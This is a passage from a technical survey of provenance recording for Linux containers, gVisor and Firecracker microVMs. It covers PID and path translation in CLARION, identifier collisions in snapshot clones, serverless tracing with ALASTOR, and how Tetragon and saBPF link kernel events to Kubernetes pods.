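2. When the process calls `pivot_root` or `chroot`, the saved directory becomes the process's path prefix.
3. When the process uses a file, CLARION adds the prefix to the file's node.
4. When the process creates a child, the child receives the same prefix.

If the saved directory was `/var/lib/docker/overlay2/<hash>/merged`, a later read of `/etc/passwd` gets the host path `/var/lib/docker/overlay2/<hash>/merged/etc/passwd`. The node also keeps the short path, which the container's users know.

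The method needs no kernel change to handle paths, but it relies on the engine moving into a directory before calling `chroot` on it. A program that called `chroot` without doing so would get the wrong prefix. Nested containers can also get the wrong prefix, because the second step replaces the old prefix instead of extending it. Their result is right only if the directory saved in the first step already includes the outer container's prefix.

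A bind mount can make a host directory appear inside a container, so that one file has two unrelated paths. CLARION adds an edge between the two directories for the `mount` call, which Chen and colleagues consider sufficient. An investigator still has to follow that edge to learn that both paths lead to the same file.

For network addresses, CLARION uses Netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters and rewrites packets. It places code before and after the address translation and compares the packet's address and port at each point. This shows that port 8000 on the host corresponds to port 4000 in the container. CLARION then searches the network namespaces for the one with the container's address, and adds the host's address and port to the matching socket. Sockets that listen on 0.0.0.0 accept connections on any local address, so CLARION compares only their ports. It also labels every socket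 with the identifier of its network namespace, to distinguish listeners that have the same address.

CLARION handles message queues, semaphores and shared memory differently. Two containers can each have a message queue with the same name, and a queue inside a container has no second name on the host that CLARION could use instead. CLARION therefore labels each object with the identifier of its IPC (inter-process communication) namespace.

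All this assumes that the kernel, the audit system and CLARION's modules are intact. An attacker who controls the kernel can falsify the record, and one who floods the system with events can cause some to go unrecorded. Chen and colleagues leave both problems to other defenses.

### How CLARION marks a container

Translation repairs the graph but does not show which part of it is a container. Chen and colleagues define a running container as a set of processes that share a PID namespace. A file or socket relates to a container if a process in that container can access it, so one file can relate to several containers.

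To apply the definition, CLARION gives each process five labels. Four identify its PID, mount, network and IPC namespaces. The fifth identifies the PID namespace that its future children will join, which may differ from its own. Three system calls change the labels:

| Call | Effect on the caller | Effect on its next child |
|---|---|---|
| `clone` with flags for new namespaces | None | Starts with labels for the new namespaces |
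| `unshare` or `setns` for a PID namespace | Only the label for future children changes | Starts in that PID namespace |
| `unshare` or `setns` for a mount, network or IPC namespace | The corresponding label changes at once | Inherits the changed label |

In a test with a small Docker container, a runc process with host PID 21473 called `unshare`. The call changed the process's mount and network labels and the label for its future children, but the process itself stayed in the host's PID namespace. It then created process 21474, which had PID 1 in the new namespace. Process 21474 switched to the container's root directory and called `execve` to run the application. If CLARION had moved 21473 into the container at the `unshare` call, it would have placed the container boundary one process too early.

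The same calls let CLARION recognize a container's start-up, which generally begins with an `unshare` or `clone` that creates namespaces and ends with an `execve` that launches the application. CLARION finds such a sequence, traces it backward and marks that part of the graph, so an investigator can treat dozens of routine setup events as one.

Whether the lineage leads back to the requester depends on the container engine. rkt, which is no longer developed, has no background service, so the lineage runs from the container back to the user's `rkt` command. Under Docker, it leads only to the services that carried out the request. To find the requester, an investigator would have to follow the connection to Docker's background service, `dockerd`, as in Winnower's case of the open port.

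### How many errors, and at what cost

Chen and colleagues ran five common container images on Docker, rkt and Mesos, and counted the errors in SPADE's graphs. They looked only at process creation and file access, and describe the counts as a lower bound. The largest node errors came from running four containers of the web server nginx at once:

| Engine | Wrong nodes (missing / extra) | Wrong edges | All edges in SPADE's graph | Separate pieces, SPADE / CLARION |
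|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 376 (135 / 241) | 7,492 | 119,128 | 49 / 31 |
| rkt | 828 (726 / 102) | 65,022 | 425,550 | 66 / 36 |
| Mesos | 1,402 (1,383 / 19) | 30,304 | 66,972 | 30 / 22 |

Extra nodes come from split processes, and missing nodes come from files that SPADE merged. Docker produced more extra nodes, while the node errors on Mesos were almost all missing nodes. Wrong edges amount to about 6% of SPADE's total on Docker, 15% on rkt and 45% on Mesos. These shares vary widely with the workload. For a single container of the Jenkins build server on Docker, SPADE had 133 wrong edges against a total of 21,024, or less than 1%.

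The number of separate pieces in a graph is a poor measure of ambiguity, because wrongly merged files join parts that should be separate. With the Redis database on rkt, the graphs from SPADE and CLARION each had 26 pieces, although SPADE's had 12,540 wrong edges. The tables include error counts only for SPADE, so they give no error rate for CLARION.

A Docker flaw from 2019, CVE-2019-14271, shows how these errors could mislead an investigator. Under certain conditions, a Docker helper process on the host loaded a library from a container's file system and ran its code outside the container. SPADE recorded the altered library under `/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/`, a path that also exists on the host. The graph therefore wrongly implied that someone had tampered with the host's library. It also showed a shell in the container, host PID 2098, starting a child that apparently did nothing, because SPADE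 had recorded the child's actions under another PID.

CLARION gave the library its real location in Docker's storage directory and connected the shell to the script that had altered the file. The helper process was outside the container but had switched to the container's root directory, so it saw the container's files. A recorder that chose the path prefix by PID namespace would have recorded the wrong path. Chen and colleagues found little difference between the two graphs for another of the three flaws they tested. That attack involved only one malicious process, so there was no chain of forks to repair, and the main gain was that CLARION showed the process was in a container.

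The CLARION paper measures overhead on a Google demonstration web shop with ten services, starting each service 100 times and adding up the start-up times. CLARION took between 0.4% and 4.2% longer than SPADE. Compared with no auditing, the increase was between 3% and 15%, most of it due to Linux audit. For two services, SPADE was almost 1% faster than Linux audit alone, even though SPADE needs Linux audit to run. That suggests random variation of about 1%, so some of CLARION's smaller increases may be noise. The test covered only start-up, and the overhead could be different when a service is busy answering requests.

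Over 24 hours with all ten services running, SPADE's logs took up 174.68 gigabytes, CLARION's 181.75 (4.05% more than SPADE's), and CamFlow's 312.56. The translation adds little data compared with the recording, which fills more than 7 gigabytes an hour for one small shop.

### Shared and nested PID namespaces

CLARION's definition of a container depends on the claim that no container runtime lets containers share a PID namespace, which was already untrue in 2021. Simonsson and colleagues had put a monitor into another Docker container's namespace in 2019, and Kubernetes offers a shared PID namespace as an option for pods. Users of Bombini, a security monitor for Linux, are instructed to start it with `docker run --pid=host`, which places the container's processes in the host's PID namespace. CLARION's definition would therefore count Bombini's processes as part of the host and not recognize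 its container.

In the pod from the first section, the web server (host PID 51002) and the log collector (51040) share a PID namespace, so CLARION would draw one boundary around both. If an intruder took over the web server, the boundary would not show whether a later process belonged to the server's container or the collector's. CLARION also labels each process with its mount namespace, which normally differs between the two containers. Defining the boundary by both PID and mount namespace would separate the containers in this pod, but not containers that shared both namespaces.

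The definition can also include groups of processes that nobody would call containers. Some ordinary programs put their helper processes in a new PID namespace for safety, and CLARION would count each such group as a container. Biederman had raised the same problem in the audit debate when he asked whether every Chrome tab was a container.

Nested containers cause a different problem. CLARION labels process 48210 on the build server with only the innermost of its three PID namespaces, so a search for everything in the outer container would return the nested engine's helper, 48195, but not 48210 or its children. The graph still records that the helper created 48210, but an investigator has to follow the lineage from the helper to find the missing processes.

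### Containers as a hypergraph

Modi, Reyad and colleagues (2023), in *Querying Container Provenance*, proposed a data structure for this last problem. They came to the problem from scientific computing, where researchers run the same container repeatedly and want to know why the results differ. In their example, a data file at `/home/work/dataset/Jan.hdf5` on the host appears as `/tmp/dataset/Jan.hdf5` in one run of the container and as `/dataset/Jan.hdf5` in a later run. The researchers know only the paths inside the container, so the host has to record that all three paths refer to the same file.

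Existing graphs store a namespace as a property of a node, so a process seems to belong to only one namespace. With a single level of containers, a query can work around this by assuming that every process is also in the host's namespace. With nested containers, that assumption no longer helps, because only some processes are in the outer container.

In an ordinary graph, an edge joins two nodes. In a hypergraph, an edge can join any number of them. Formally, a hypergraph is a pair *H* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is a set of nodes and each hyperedge in *E* is a non-empty subset of *V*. A namespace can then be a hyperedge that contains all its members, and a process can belong to several hyperedges at once. Modi and colleagues store this as a matrix with a row for each node and a column for each hyperedge. For the build server, with an unrelated host process added for contrast, it would look like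 this:

| Process | Host namespace | Outer container | Inner container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host PID 1200 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Host PID 48195 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Host PID 48210 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The column for the outer container now correctly gives 48195 and 48210. Two processes share a namespace if any column has a 1 for both.

Representing lineage also requires directed hyperedges. A directed hyperedge *e* starts at a set of nodes called its tail, *T*(*e*), and ends at a set called its head, *H*(*e*). The two sets share no nodes. For example, one hyperedge could run from a process to the three pathnames of the file it wrote. A path through the hypergraph enters each node through the head of one hyperedge and leaves through the tail of the next.

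Modi and colleagues want to avoid cycles in the provenance graph, because queries that combine several conditions can take exponential time on a graph that has them. Ordinary provenance graphs avoid cycles by creating a new version of a file or process when data flows into it. PID namespaces do not reintroduce cycles, because a process can place its children in its own namespace or one below it, but never in one above.

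Their argument for mount namespaces is weaker. They reason that `chroot` and `pivot_root` remove the host's file system from the container's view, so a process in the container can't reach the host's files. But `chroot` by itself removes nothing, and a bind mount deliberately keeps a host directory within reach. A container can write a file there, a host process can read it and write another, and the container can read that one. The separation of the file systems would not prevent cycles in this exchange, though versioning still would.

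Modi and colleagues tested the idea on three existing logs from Docker and Kubernetes systems, which they loaded into Postgres. Each log had between about 470,000 and 1.1 million nodes. The smallest had 2,958 processes and 6,140 files, counting all versions of an object once, and in it they identified 209 "hyperprocesses" and 1,499 "hyperfiles". They found 659 and 593 hyperprocesses in the other two, so these structures do occur in real logs. They also state that the hypergraph answers complex lineage queries more efficiently than an ordinary graph, but they report no query times.

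## Sandboxes that run their own kernel, 2018–2026

CLARION can look up a containerized process's host PID because the host kernel created the process. In a sandbox with its own kernel, such as a microVM, the inner kernel creates and numbers the processes, so they have no host PIDs. A tracer has to record events inside the sandbox and tag them with an identifier that the host also uses for that sandbox.

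Two designs for sandboxes that run their own kernel became public around 2018. Google's gVisor puts a kernel written as an ordinary program between the application and the host. The other design uses virtual machines. Amazon's Firecracker runs microVMs, and the Kata Containers runtime puts containers inside virtual machines.

### What gVisor exports

When a program in a gVisor sandbox calls `fork`, gVisor adds the child to its own process table without passing the call to the host kernel. A monitor on the host can observe gVisor's own processes and their system calls, but not which sandboxed program started which.

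Falco is an open-source monitor that compares system calls with a set of security rules. It normally collects the calls in the host kernel, but gVisor intercepts them before they get there (Guerra, Susini and Jiménez Miras, 2022). According to InfoQ (2022), neither Falco's kernel module nor its eBPF probe could monitor calls inside the sandbox. Engineers from Google and the security company Sysdig therefore had gVisor send its own events to Falco over a local socket.

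The documentation for this feature, gVisor's *seccheck* (2025), lists 973 trace points, which are places in gVisor's code that can emit an event. Most mark the start or end of a system call, and others mark the start of a container or the creation of a process. For most events a user can request the process's PID, start time, name and user, and the container's identifier. gVisor leaves these fields off by default, and none of them gives the process's PID on the host.

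In the documentation's example, a `bash` loop runs as PID 1 and starts `sleep 5` again and again. One round produces these events, among others:

| Event | Process recorded | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| `fork` begins | PID 1, `bash` | |
| Process created | None | New PID 110 and its start time |
| `fork` ends | PID 1, `bash` | Result 110 |
| `execve` begins | PID 110, `bash` | `/bin/sleep`, with argument 5 |

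The caller's PID and the result of `fork` come from the same kernel, so they match. The split that SPADE produced for containers therefore does not occur.

However, the sample configuration leaves out the container identifier. One monitor can serve every sandbox on a machine, and each sandbox may have its own PID 1 and PID 110. Each sandbox opens its own connection, so the monitor can keep their events separate by storing the connection with each event. Otherwise, unrelated processes with the same PID look like a single process.

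The process-creation event also lacks the parent's PID, because the sample requests no extra fields for it. A reader gets the parent from the event for the end of `fork`. A sample configuration from Upwind, a security vendor, requests the container identifier when a program starts. It too enables process creation without extra fields, and it doesn't enable the `fork` events. With that configuration alone, the events would show that PID 110 existed but not that PID 1 had started it.

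gVisor (2022) also lists the ability to separate processes that someone started in a running container from outside. On an ordinary Linux host, these are the processes whose parent PID reads as zero inside the container.

The record can still have gaps. If a user turns on tracing after the container has started, as in the example, earlier forks are missing. Turning it on when the sandbox is created avoids this. If the monitor stops responding, gVisor tries to send each event a set number of times and then drops it. A high number of retries can slow the application considerably. gVisor counts the dropped events, so an investigator can tell from the count that some are missing, but not which link in the lineage is broken.

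Falco stopped reading these events when *v0.44.0* (2026), released on May 26, dropped gVisor support. The previous version's documentation had advised users to switch to another event source, such as Falco's modern eBPF probe. A probe in the host kernel cannot replace the lost events, since gVisor handles the calls before they reach that kernel. gVisor still exports the events, and other monitors can read them.

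### Virtual machines and the process that stands for them

Unlike runc, Kata Containers starts a virtual machine, where a program called the Kata agent starts the container's process. In Kubernetes, it creates one virtual machine per pod. Each container in the pod is a group of processes with namespaces and a cgroup in the guest kernel.

On the host, the whole pod usually appears as a virtual machine monitor (the program that runs the virtual machine), which may be QEMU, Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor. A fourth option, Dragonball, is a library that runs within Kata's own runtime process, so the host has no separate monitor process.

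Early versions of Kata Containers ran another process that could mislead a tracer. Container software on the host was designed to supervise a process for each container, but it could not reach the real process in the guest. Kata therefore started a stand-in on the host, which forwarded signals and input to the real process. The stand-in had a host PID, but if the container's program opened a file, that call would not appear among the stand-in's system calls.

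PID translation works again inside the guest because the guest's containers share a kernel. Suppose a container's first process has PID 311 in the guest's initial namespace. Its `NSpid` line in the guest would read `311 1`, and a recorder such as CLARION could in principle run there and translate between the two PIDs, but 311 would still not be a host PID.

*Ant Group's Cloud Workload Protection Platform (Ant CWPP)*, from Kata Containers, describes a production system that combines Kata with eBPF, so kernel events are recorded alongside Kata in production as well as in research.

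### A worked example with three identifiers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched Lambda MicroVMs in June 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). The service gives each user session or AI agent its own Firecracker machine and assigns each machine an identifier. AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs* gives the example `mvm-01234567-abcd-ef01-2345-6789abcdef01`, shortened here to `mvm-0123`.

Suppose this machine runs as a Firecracker process with host PID 61200. Inside it, a shell with guest PID 57 starts `curl`, a download tool, with guest PID 58. (The PIDs are invented.) An investigator could establish these links:

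| Link | Source | Who or what has to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Guest PID 57 started guest PID 58 | Recorder in the guest | The guest kernel and the recorder |
| Host PID 61200 runs `mvm-0123` | Launch log on the host | The host's operator |
| Guest PID 58 ran in `mvm-0123` | Label on the guest's events | Whichever side added the label |
| Guest PID 58 ran under host PID 61200 | The two previous links combined | Both sides |
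| A given account requested `mvm-0123` | The platform's request log | The platform's operator |

The third link depends on whether the guest or the host adds the label. If the recorder in the guest adds it, an intruder who controls the guest could write another machine's identifier and make it appear that `curl` ran there. The host can prevent this by giving each machine its own channel for events and adding the label on arrival. The intruder could still falsify PIDs within `mvm-0123`, but could not attribute the events to another machine.

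In a Kata pod with several containers, the machine identifier shows only which pod an event came from, so the guest recorder also has to supply the container's identifier.

The host PID identifies a machine only temporarily. According to Firecracker, a user can save a running machine as a snapshot and later load it in a different Firecracker process. `curl` would then continue as guest PID 58 under a new host PID, and a tracer that identified the machine by its host PID could record one guest process as two. AWS can suspend an idle machine and later restore its memory and disk, keeping the same `mvm` identifier.

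The request log can identify the account that requested a sandbox, but not the process in another sandbox that caused the request. AWS lets the caller include up to 16 kilobytes of text, which the platform delivers to the new machine along with the machine's identifier. The documentation suggests using this text for tenant IDs and session tokens. A caller could also include its own sandbox identifier and PID, which would link the new sandbox to the process that requested it, though the link would be only as trustworthy as the caller. This link is missing when a container asks the host's Docker engine for another container.

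### ALASTOR: recording without access to the host

An AWS customer could not observe host PID 61200, because the host belongs to AWS. Customers of serverless platforms, which run short functions on request and choose the machines, have had this problem longer. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the only way to capture system calls in such restricted environments is `ptrace`, the Linux call that lets one process observe another.

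*Alastor* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022) describes a provenance recorder built on this basis. ALASTOR runs inside each function's container and records what the function's processes do with `strace`, a tool based on `ptrace`. All PIDs come from the container's own namespace, so ALASTOR doesn't need to translate them as CLARION does. It reads the container's identifier from `/proc/self/cgroup`.

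A workflow in a serverless application often passes through several functions in different containers, with no forks between them. ALASTOR joins the functions through their network requests:

1. When a request arrives, a handler in the container forks a process for it. The handler's log ties the request's ID to that process's PID.
2. If a process sends a request of its own, the `ss` utility shows which network port the process uses, and a proxy in the container shows which web request left from that port.
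3. The platform's gateway logs each request between functions. A second log ties each network address to a container.

A central program collects the graphs from the containers and adds the gateway's links. An investigator can then follow a path from a process in one container, through the gateway, to the process that another container started for the request. When a container shuts down, it sends the central program any part of its graph not yet collected, because the container's own copy is lost at shutdown.

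The central program runs on the platform's control plane, the machines that manage the service, and uses the platform's logs. A customer could therefore run ALASTOR's recorder without host access, but would need the operator's help to join the functions. Datta and colleagues used OpenFaaS, an open-source platform they could modify, which ran functions in ordinary containers. In a microVM, the recorder could still use `strace`, but it might have to get the machine's identifier from somewhere other than the cgroup file.

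ALASTOR's evaluation used an online shop with 13 functions and a deliberately added backdoor. An attacker's first request made the credit-card function download a script. A second request reached the same container, which the platform had kept running to save start-up time, and the script copied the card database. ALASTOR's graph linked the two requests through the script file, which the first had written and the second had run. Epsagon, a commercial tool for tracing serverless functions, drew the same diagram for normal and malicious requests. The only sign of the attack in Epsagon was that the credit-card function took 116 milliseconds instead of about 2.

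On average, ALASTOR made the shop's functions respond 13.74% more slowly and slowed a second application, which handles security alerts, by 6.22%. Some functions slowed much more. The time for a shop function that looks up prices rose 42%, from 8.1 to 11.5 milliseconds. (The paper labels these two times the other way round, but lists this function among those with the highest overhead.) A function that analyzes text slowed by 99.8%, from 1.23 to 2.45 seconds, because it makes many system calls. At ten requests per second, its estimated monthly computing charge would rise from $66.21 to $130.85.

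With only one container per function, ALASTOR could not handle more than 200 requests per second and began dropping some. The unmodified platform also dropped requests at that point but kept working slowly. Storage was a smaller problem. After filtering and compression, 30 million requests a month would produce an estimated 6.57 gigabytes of logs.

### Two machines with the same past

Starting a virtual machine and its software takes time, so platforms often start both once, save a snapshot and restore it for each new user. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the snapshot contains the memory of every running process, including background programs. Every machine restored from the snapshot continues from the same moment.

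The guest's process table is part of that memory. If a web server had PID 57 when AWS took the snapshot, it has PID 57 in every clone, with the same parent and start time since boot. Adding the start time to the PID therefore does not distinguish the copies. The kernel's counter for new PIDs is also in memory, so the first new process in each clone is likely to get the same PID.

Linux creates a random boot ID each time it starts, and a log collector might use it to identify the machine. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* warns that all clones of a snapshot read the same one. Suppose two clones of the AWS image each run one command:

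| | First clone | Second clone |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ID | `7c1e…` | `7c1e…` |
| Web server | Guest PID 57 | Guest PID 57 |
| First new process | Guest PID 61, `git` | Guest PID 61, `curl` |
| Identifier from the platform | `mvm-0123` | `mvm-89ab` |

A graph that identified processes by boot ID and PID would show a single process 61 that ran both `git` and `curl`, combining two users' activity. Container graphs have the same ambiguity error, but here it affects every process in the machine. Only the identifier in the last row reliably separates the clones, because the platform assigns it outside the machine and after the restore.

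Software inside the guest cannot fix this with identifiers it created earlier. Brooker (2022) points out that clones share even the contents of their processor registers, and that many systems rely on random identifiers to label requests in their logs. Every clone has a copy of any such identifier generated before the snapshot. Network addresses may not help either, since the slides for *#snapsafety* (2024), an AWS talk at FOSDEM, list duplicate IP and hardware addresses among the effects of cloning.

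AWS delivers the new identifier by sending a web request to the customer's application after the restore. Outside traffic reaches the machine only after the application has answered, but background programs from the snapshot may already be running. Because the request goes only to the application, the application would have to pass the identifier on to any separate recorder, which would have to hold back events until it arrived. A host that labels events by channel does not have to wait for the identifier.

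### The virtual machine generation identifier

A guest also needs a way to detect that it is a clone. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) considered two mechanisms for problems of this kind: the virtual machine generation identifier (VMGenID) and `MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND`, which erases chosen parts of memory when the machine is suspended. A recorder that kept its identifier in that memory would find it gone after the restore and could request a new one.

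The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* defines the virtual machine generation ID as a random 128-bit number that the virtual machine monitor places in memory the guest can read. When the monitor restores or copies the machine, it changes the number and notifies the guest. The number stays the same when the machine restarts, pauses briefly or moves to another host while running.

Firecracker supports VMGenID. Linux has supported it since version 5.18 on machines that use ACPI, and since 6.10 on those that use DeviceTree. After a restore, Linux waits briefly before mixing the new number into its random number generator, which stops clones from producing the same random values. Since version 6.8, Linux has also notified ordinary programs once the mixing is complete.

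*#snapsafe* (Chalios, 2022) notes that identifiers programs had already created stay identical after a clone. The boot ID also stays the same.

VMGenID is also an imperfect name for a machine, as a comparison with the boot ID shows:

| Event | Boot ID | VMGenID |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Changes | Stays the same |
| Clone from a snapshot | Stays the same | Changes |
| Suspend to a snapshot and restore | Stays the same | Changes |

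After a restart, the guest assigns PIDs from the beginning, so VMGenID and PID together could refer to two different processes. Combining VMGenID with the boot ID would solve this and also separate clones, but it would cause fragmentation in the third row's case. A machine suspended overnight would have a new VMGenID in the morning, and a graph would show each of its processes twice. The platform's `mvm` identifier does not have this problem, since AWS keeps it through suspension. VMGenID is more useful as a signal that a recorder should query the platform to find out which machine it is now in.

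### What the recorded code can reach

A recorder in the guest can capture forks, program names and files that the host cannot, but an intruder in the guest may be able to interfere with the recorder. ALASTOR is especially exposed because it runs in the same container as the function and stores its graph there until the central program collects it. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the container could erase entries or stop new ones from leaving it. They suggest sending logs more often and adding cryptographic checks to reveal changes. Neither measure would recover events that the attacker kept ALASTOR from recording.

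An attacker may not need full control to block `strace`. Linux allows only one tracer per process, and Houssel and colleagues point out that a malicious process can take that place itself. They rate recording inside the kernel as more robust, because by default only privileged users can load kernel modules or eBPF programs. In a microVM, this protection depends on the guest user's privileges. Sandboxed code running as root with full privileges in the guest could unload the recorder or alter the kernel that supplies the events.

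gVisor's arrangement is stronger against this attack. The code that emits the events is part of gVisor, outside the application's control, and gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* places the program that receives them outside the sandbox. Being root inside the sandbox isn't enough to turn off the trace. An attacker would first have to break into gVisor's kernel, after which its events would no longer be reliable.

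A recorder inside a kernel can still log false values in some fields. Many system calls take an address in the program's memory, where the kernel finds a file name or other argument. A program can change that memory after the recorder reads it and before the kernel uses it. Houssel and colleagues count 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 as vulnerable to this. Lineage is less exposed than other information because `fork` returns the child's PID as a plain number. The program path given to `execve` is exposed, so a record could show the right parent and child with the wrong program. Security hooks deeper in the kernel are more resistant because they run after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments.

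The host can check some of what the guest reports, but it cannot fill in the missing processes. All of a microVM's network traffic passes through the host. If the host logs a connection from `mvm-0123` to an outside server and the guest's record shows no process making it, that record is incomplete or false. The host's log would show which microVM sent the data and when, but not which process sent it.

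## Recording per container and linking it to Kubernetes, 2021–2026

When containers share the host's kernel, a monitor on the host can read each process's host PID directly. It still has to find out which container and Kubernetes pod the process belongs to. Many current monitors do this by reading the process's cgroup identifier in the kernel, matching it to a container, and then matching the container to a pod.

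### The cgroup as a stand-in for the container

According to the Linux kernel's *Control Group v2*, every process belongs to exactly one cgroup, and a new process starts in its parent's cgroup. Each container normally has its own cgroup, so its processes inherit a marker that needs no new kernel feature and is much like the number Briggs wanted to add to audit.

The marker also covers commands that a user runs in an existing container with `kubectl exec`. Such a process has parent PID 0 inside the container, but the runtime puts it in the container's cgroup, so a monitor can still assign it to the right container.

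However, a process can change its cgroup, but never its PID namespace. If a privileged program moves a process to another cgroup, the process's existing children stay in the old one. A monitor would then assign the parent and children to different containers.

IO Visor's *Special Filtering* describes how a set of eBPF tools can filter by cgroup. One of them, `execsnoop`, prints each program as it starts. If a user gives it a table of cgroup IDs, it prints only the programs started in those cgroups. That is enough to watch one known container, but the output doesn't name the container or its pod.

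### One event, from the kernel to the pod

Tetragon, an open-source monitor for Kubernetes, adds those names. Its documentation includes a sample event from a pod called `xwing`, and slides on Speaker Deck outline the steps by which Tetragon connects such an event to its pod:

| Step | Where it happens | Result for the Tetragon sample |
|---|---|---|
| Read the PIDs | eBPF program in the kernel | 52699 on the host, 49 in the container |
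| Read the cgroup | eBPF program in the kernel | The cgroup's identifier |
| Find the container | Tetragon's agent, outside the kernel | `551e161c47d8…` |
| Find the pod | Tetragon's agent, from a copy of Kubernetes data | `xwing` |

The first two steps happen while the kernel handles the process's own call, so the process cannot exit before they happen. The other two happen later and depend on information from outside the kernel.

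For the third step, Tetragon can use either the cgroup's name, which Tetragon's *Reference* gives as the default, or its number. The name normally contains the container's ID, so Tetragon can identify the container from the event even after the container has gone. To use the number, Tetragon needs a table that matches cgroup numbers to container IDs. It fills this table through a hook in the container runtime or by querying the runtime, as pkg.go.dev's *cgidmap* (2024) explains. If a container disappears before Tetragon adds its entry, Tetragon can't match the number to a container ID.

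For the fourth step, Tetragon watches the Kubernetes API server, which holds the cluster's records, and keeps a local copy of the pod data. The sample's container had been running for 11 minutes, more than enough time for that data to arrive.

A short-lived container leaves much less time. Suppose a container starts, runs `curl` after 50 milliseconds and exits after 200. The event may reach Tetragon's agent before Kubernetes has published the container's ID. Tetragon holds the event and, by default, retries the lookup up to 15 times, two seconds apart. If the pod data arrives within that time, about 30 seconds, Tetragon adds the pod name to the event. If the data doesn't arrive, perhaps because the connection to the API server is down, Tetragon sends the event with the host PID but no pod information. The event also lacks the process's PID inside the container, because Tetragon's event format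 stores it under the pod's container.

The default export settings could then keep the event out of Tetragon's log file. When an administrator installs Tetragon with its standard Kubernetes package, the log omits events with an empty Kubernetes namespace. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named group of pods and is unrelated to the kernel's namespaces.) This filter is meant to exclude the host's own processes, but an event whose pod lookup failed also has no Kubernetes namespace, so the filter would probably remove it too. Programs that read Tetragon's live event stream would still receive it.

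Falco has a similar gap. Its documentation warns that container details may be missing if an event arrives before the container lookup has finished.

### Registering a container before it starts

Tetragon offers a way to avoid the race. Tetragon's *Runtime Hooks* describes a small program that the container runtime calls during container creation. It passes the new container's details to Tetragon's agent before the container runs anything. In a sample log from Tetragon's *Configure Runtime Hooks*, the message includes this cgroup path, with both identifiers shortened here:

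`/kubepods/besteffort/podd4e74de2-…/crio-828977b42e31…`

The path contains the pod's identifier after `pod` and the container's after `crio-`, so Tetragon can link the cgroup to both before the first event. The exchange took about two milliseconds.

In another sample, the hook timed out after trying to reach the agent for ten seconds. An administrator then has to choose whether to let the container start unmonitored or block it. By default, the hook lets containers start if they are in Tetragon's own Kubernetes namespace, because blocking them could prevent a stopped agent from restarting. Administrators can add other namespaces to this exception.

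The standard package does not enable the hooks, which matters most for rules that tell Tetragon to record extra events in particular pods. According to Tetragon's *K8s Policy Filtering*, without the hooks Tetragon applies these rules on a best-effort basis, using data from the API server. A rule may therefore take effect only after the container has started. Tetragon does not record the extra events that occur before then, so a later lookup cannot recover them.

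### saBPF: attaching a recorder to one container

Tetragon normally observes the whole machine and sorts events by container. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* (Lim, Stelea and colleagues, 2021) presented saBPF, a modified kernel that lets an eBPF program run only for one container or pod. The program attaches to a cgroup and to a Linux Security Modules (LSM) hook, the same kind of hook that CamFlow uses.

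When a process triggers a hook, for example by opening a file, saBPF looks up the process's cgroup. It then walks up the hierarchy to the root cgroup and runs every program attached to that hook along the way. In Kubernetes, each pod has a cgroup with its containers' cgroups below it. A program on a container's cgroup therefore records that container, and a program on the pod's cgroup records all the containers in the pod.

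Lim and colleagues considered creating a new namespace for auditing instead. They decided against it because container software would have needed substantial changes to use it, while eBPF already used cgroups to filter network traffic. Biederman had raised the same objection to the audit number.

ProvBPF is a provenance recorder built on saBPF. Lim and colleagues ran it alongside an intrusion detection program in a sidecar, an extra container in the same pod as the application. The sidecar recorded only its own pod, so the recording added no overhead to other pods on the machine. ProvBPF had to exclude its own processes, because recording them would have produced an endless stream of new events.

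The recorder also had to attach its own data to kernel objects. Linux already let eBPF programs do this for processes, sockets, cgroups and inodes (the kernel's records of files). saBPF added open files, credentials, messages and two other types. The kernel deletes the data along with the object, so a new object cannot inherit an old one's history.

ProvBPF was faster than CamFlow with equivalent settings. A fork took 295.55 microseconds without recording, 317.78 with ProvBPF (about 8% longer) and 344.15 with CamFlow (about 16% longer, although the paper prints 13%). Compiling a kernel took 5% longer with ProvBPF and 19% longer with CamFlow. CamFlow's developers had measured a far smaller slowdown in 2017, so these percentages depend heavily on the kernel version and settings.

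Much of ProvBPF's advantage came from fixing its recording rules in advance and including only the code that a user's rules require. CamFlow checks its rules at every event, and these checks accumulate because one system call can trigger many hooks. An `execve` triggers at least four, plus one for each directory in the program's path.

A recorder attached to a single pod doesn't capture how the runtime and its helper processes created the container, because they work outside the pod's cgroup. The lineage graph therefore begins inside the container, and an investigator who wants to know who requested the container needs a second record from the host.

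### Linux 6.0 and nested cgroups

Fomichev (2022), in *bpf*, proposed a similar feature for the standard kernel in March 2022, and Linux 6.0 included it. It works only with cgroup v2.

A program attached to a container's cgroup also runs for processes in cgroups nested below it. The new feature follows the existing rules for other eBPF programs on cgroups, which Starovoitov set out. The kernel first runs programs on the innermost cgroup, then those on its parent, and so on upward. However, a program can give way to one further down, depending on a flag its owner sets:

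- With `BPF_F_ALLOW_MULTI`, the program runs in addition to any programs on nested cgroups.
- With `BPF_F_ALLOW_OVERRIDE`, the program does not run if a nested cgroup has one of its own.
- With neither flag, the kernel does not allow programs on nested cgroups.

A kernel test by Starovoitov, in *samples/bpf*, shows the effect on five cgroups, each inside the one before:

| Cgroup | Programs | Flag | Runs for an event in cgroup 5? |
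|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (outermost) | A, B | Multi | Yes |
| 2 | C | Override | No |
| 3 | D | Multi | Yes |
| 4 | E | Override | No |
| 5 (innermost) | F | None | Yes |

The programs run in the order F, D, A, B. If the owner removes F, E runs in its place. A recorder on an outer container should therefore use the multi flag, because otherwise a nested program on the same hook could prevent it from running.

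On the build server from the first section, the nested engine would normally create the inner container's cgroup below the outer container's, so a recorder attached to the outer container would also capture process 48210 in the inner one. It would miss a container requested from the host's Docker engine, because that engine would create the new cgroup elsewhere in the hierarchy.

For many hooks that involve a socket, Fomichev's final patch in *bpf* selects the recorder using the cgroup associated with the socket, not the cgroup of the calling process. If a process in one container passes an open socket to a process in another, the kernel might then run the first container's recorder for an action taken in the second.

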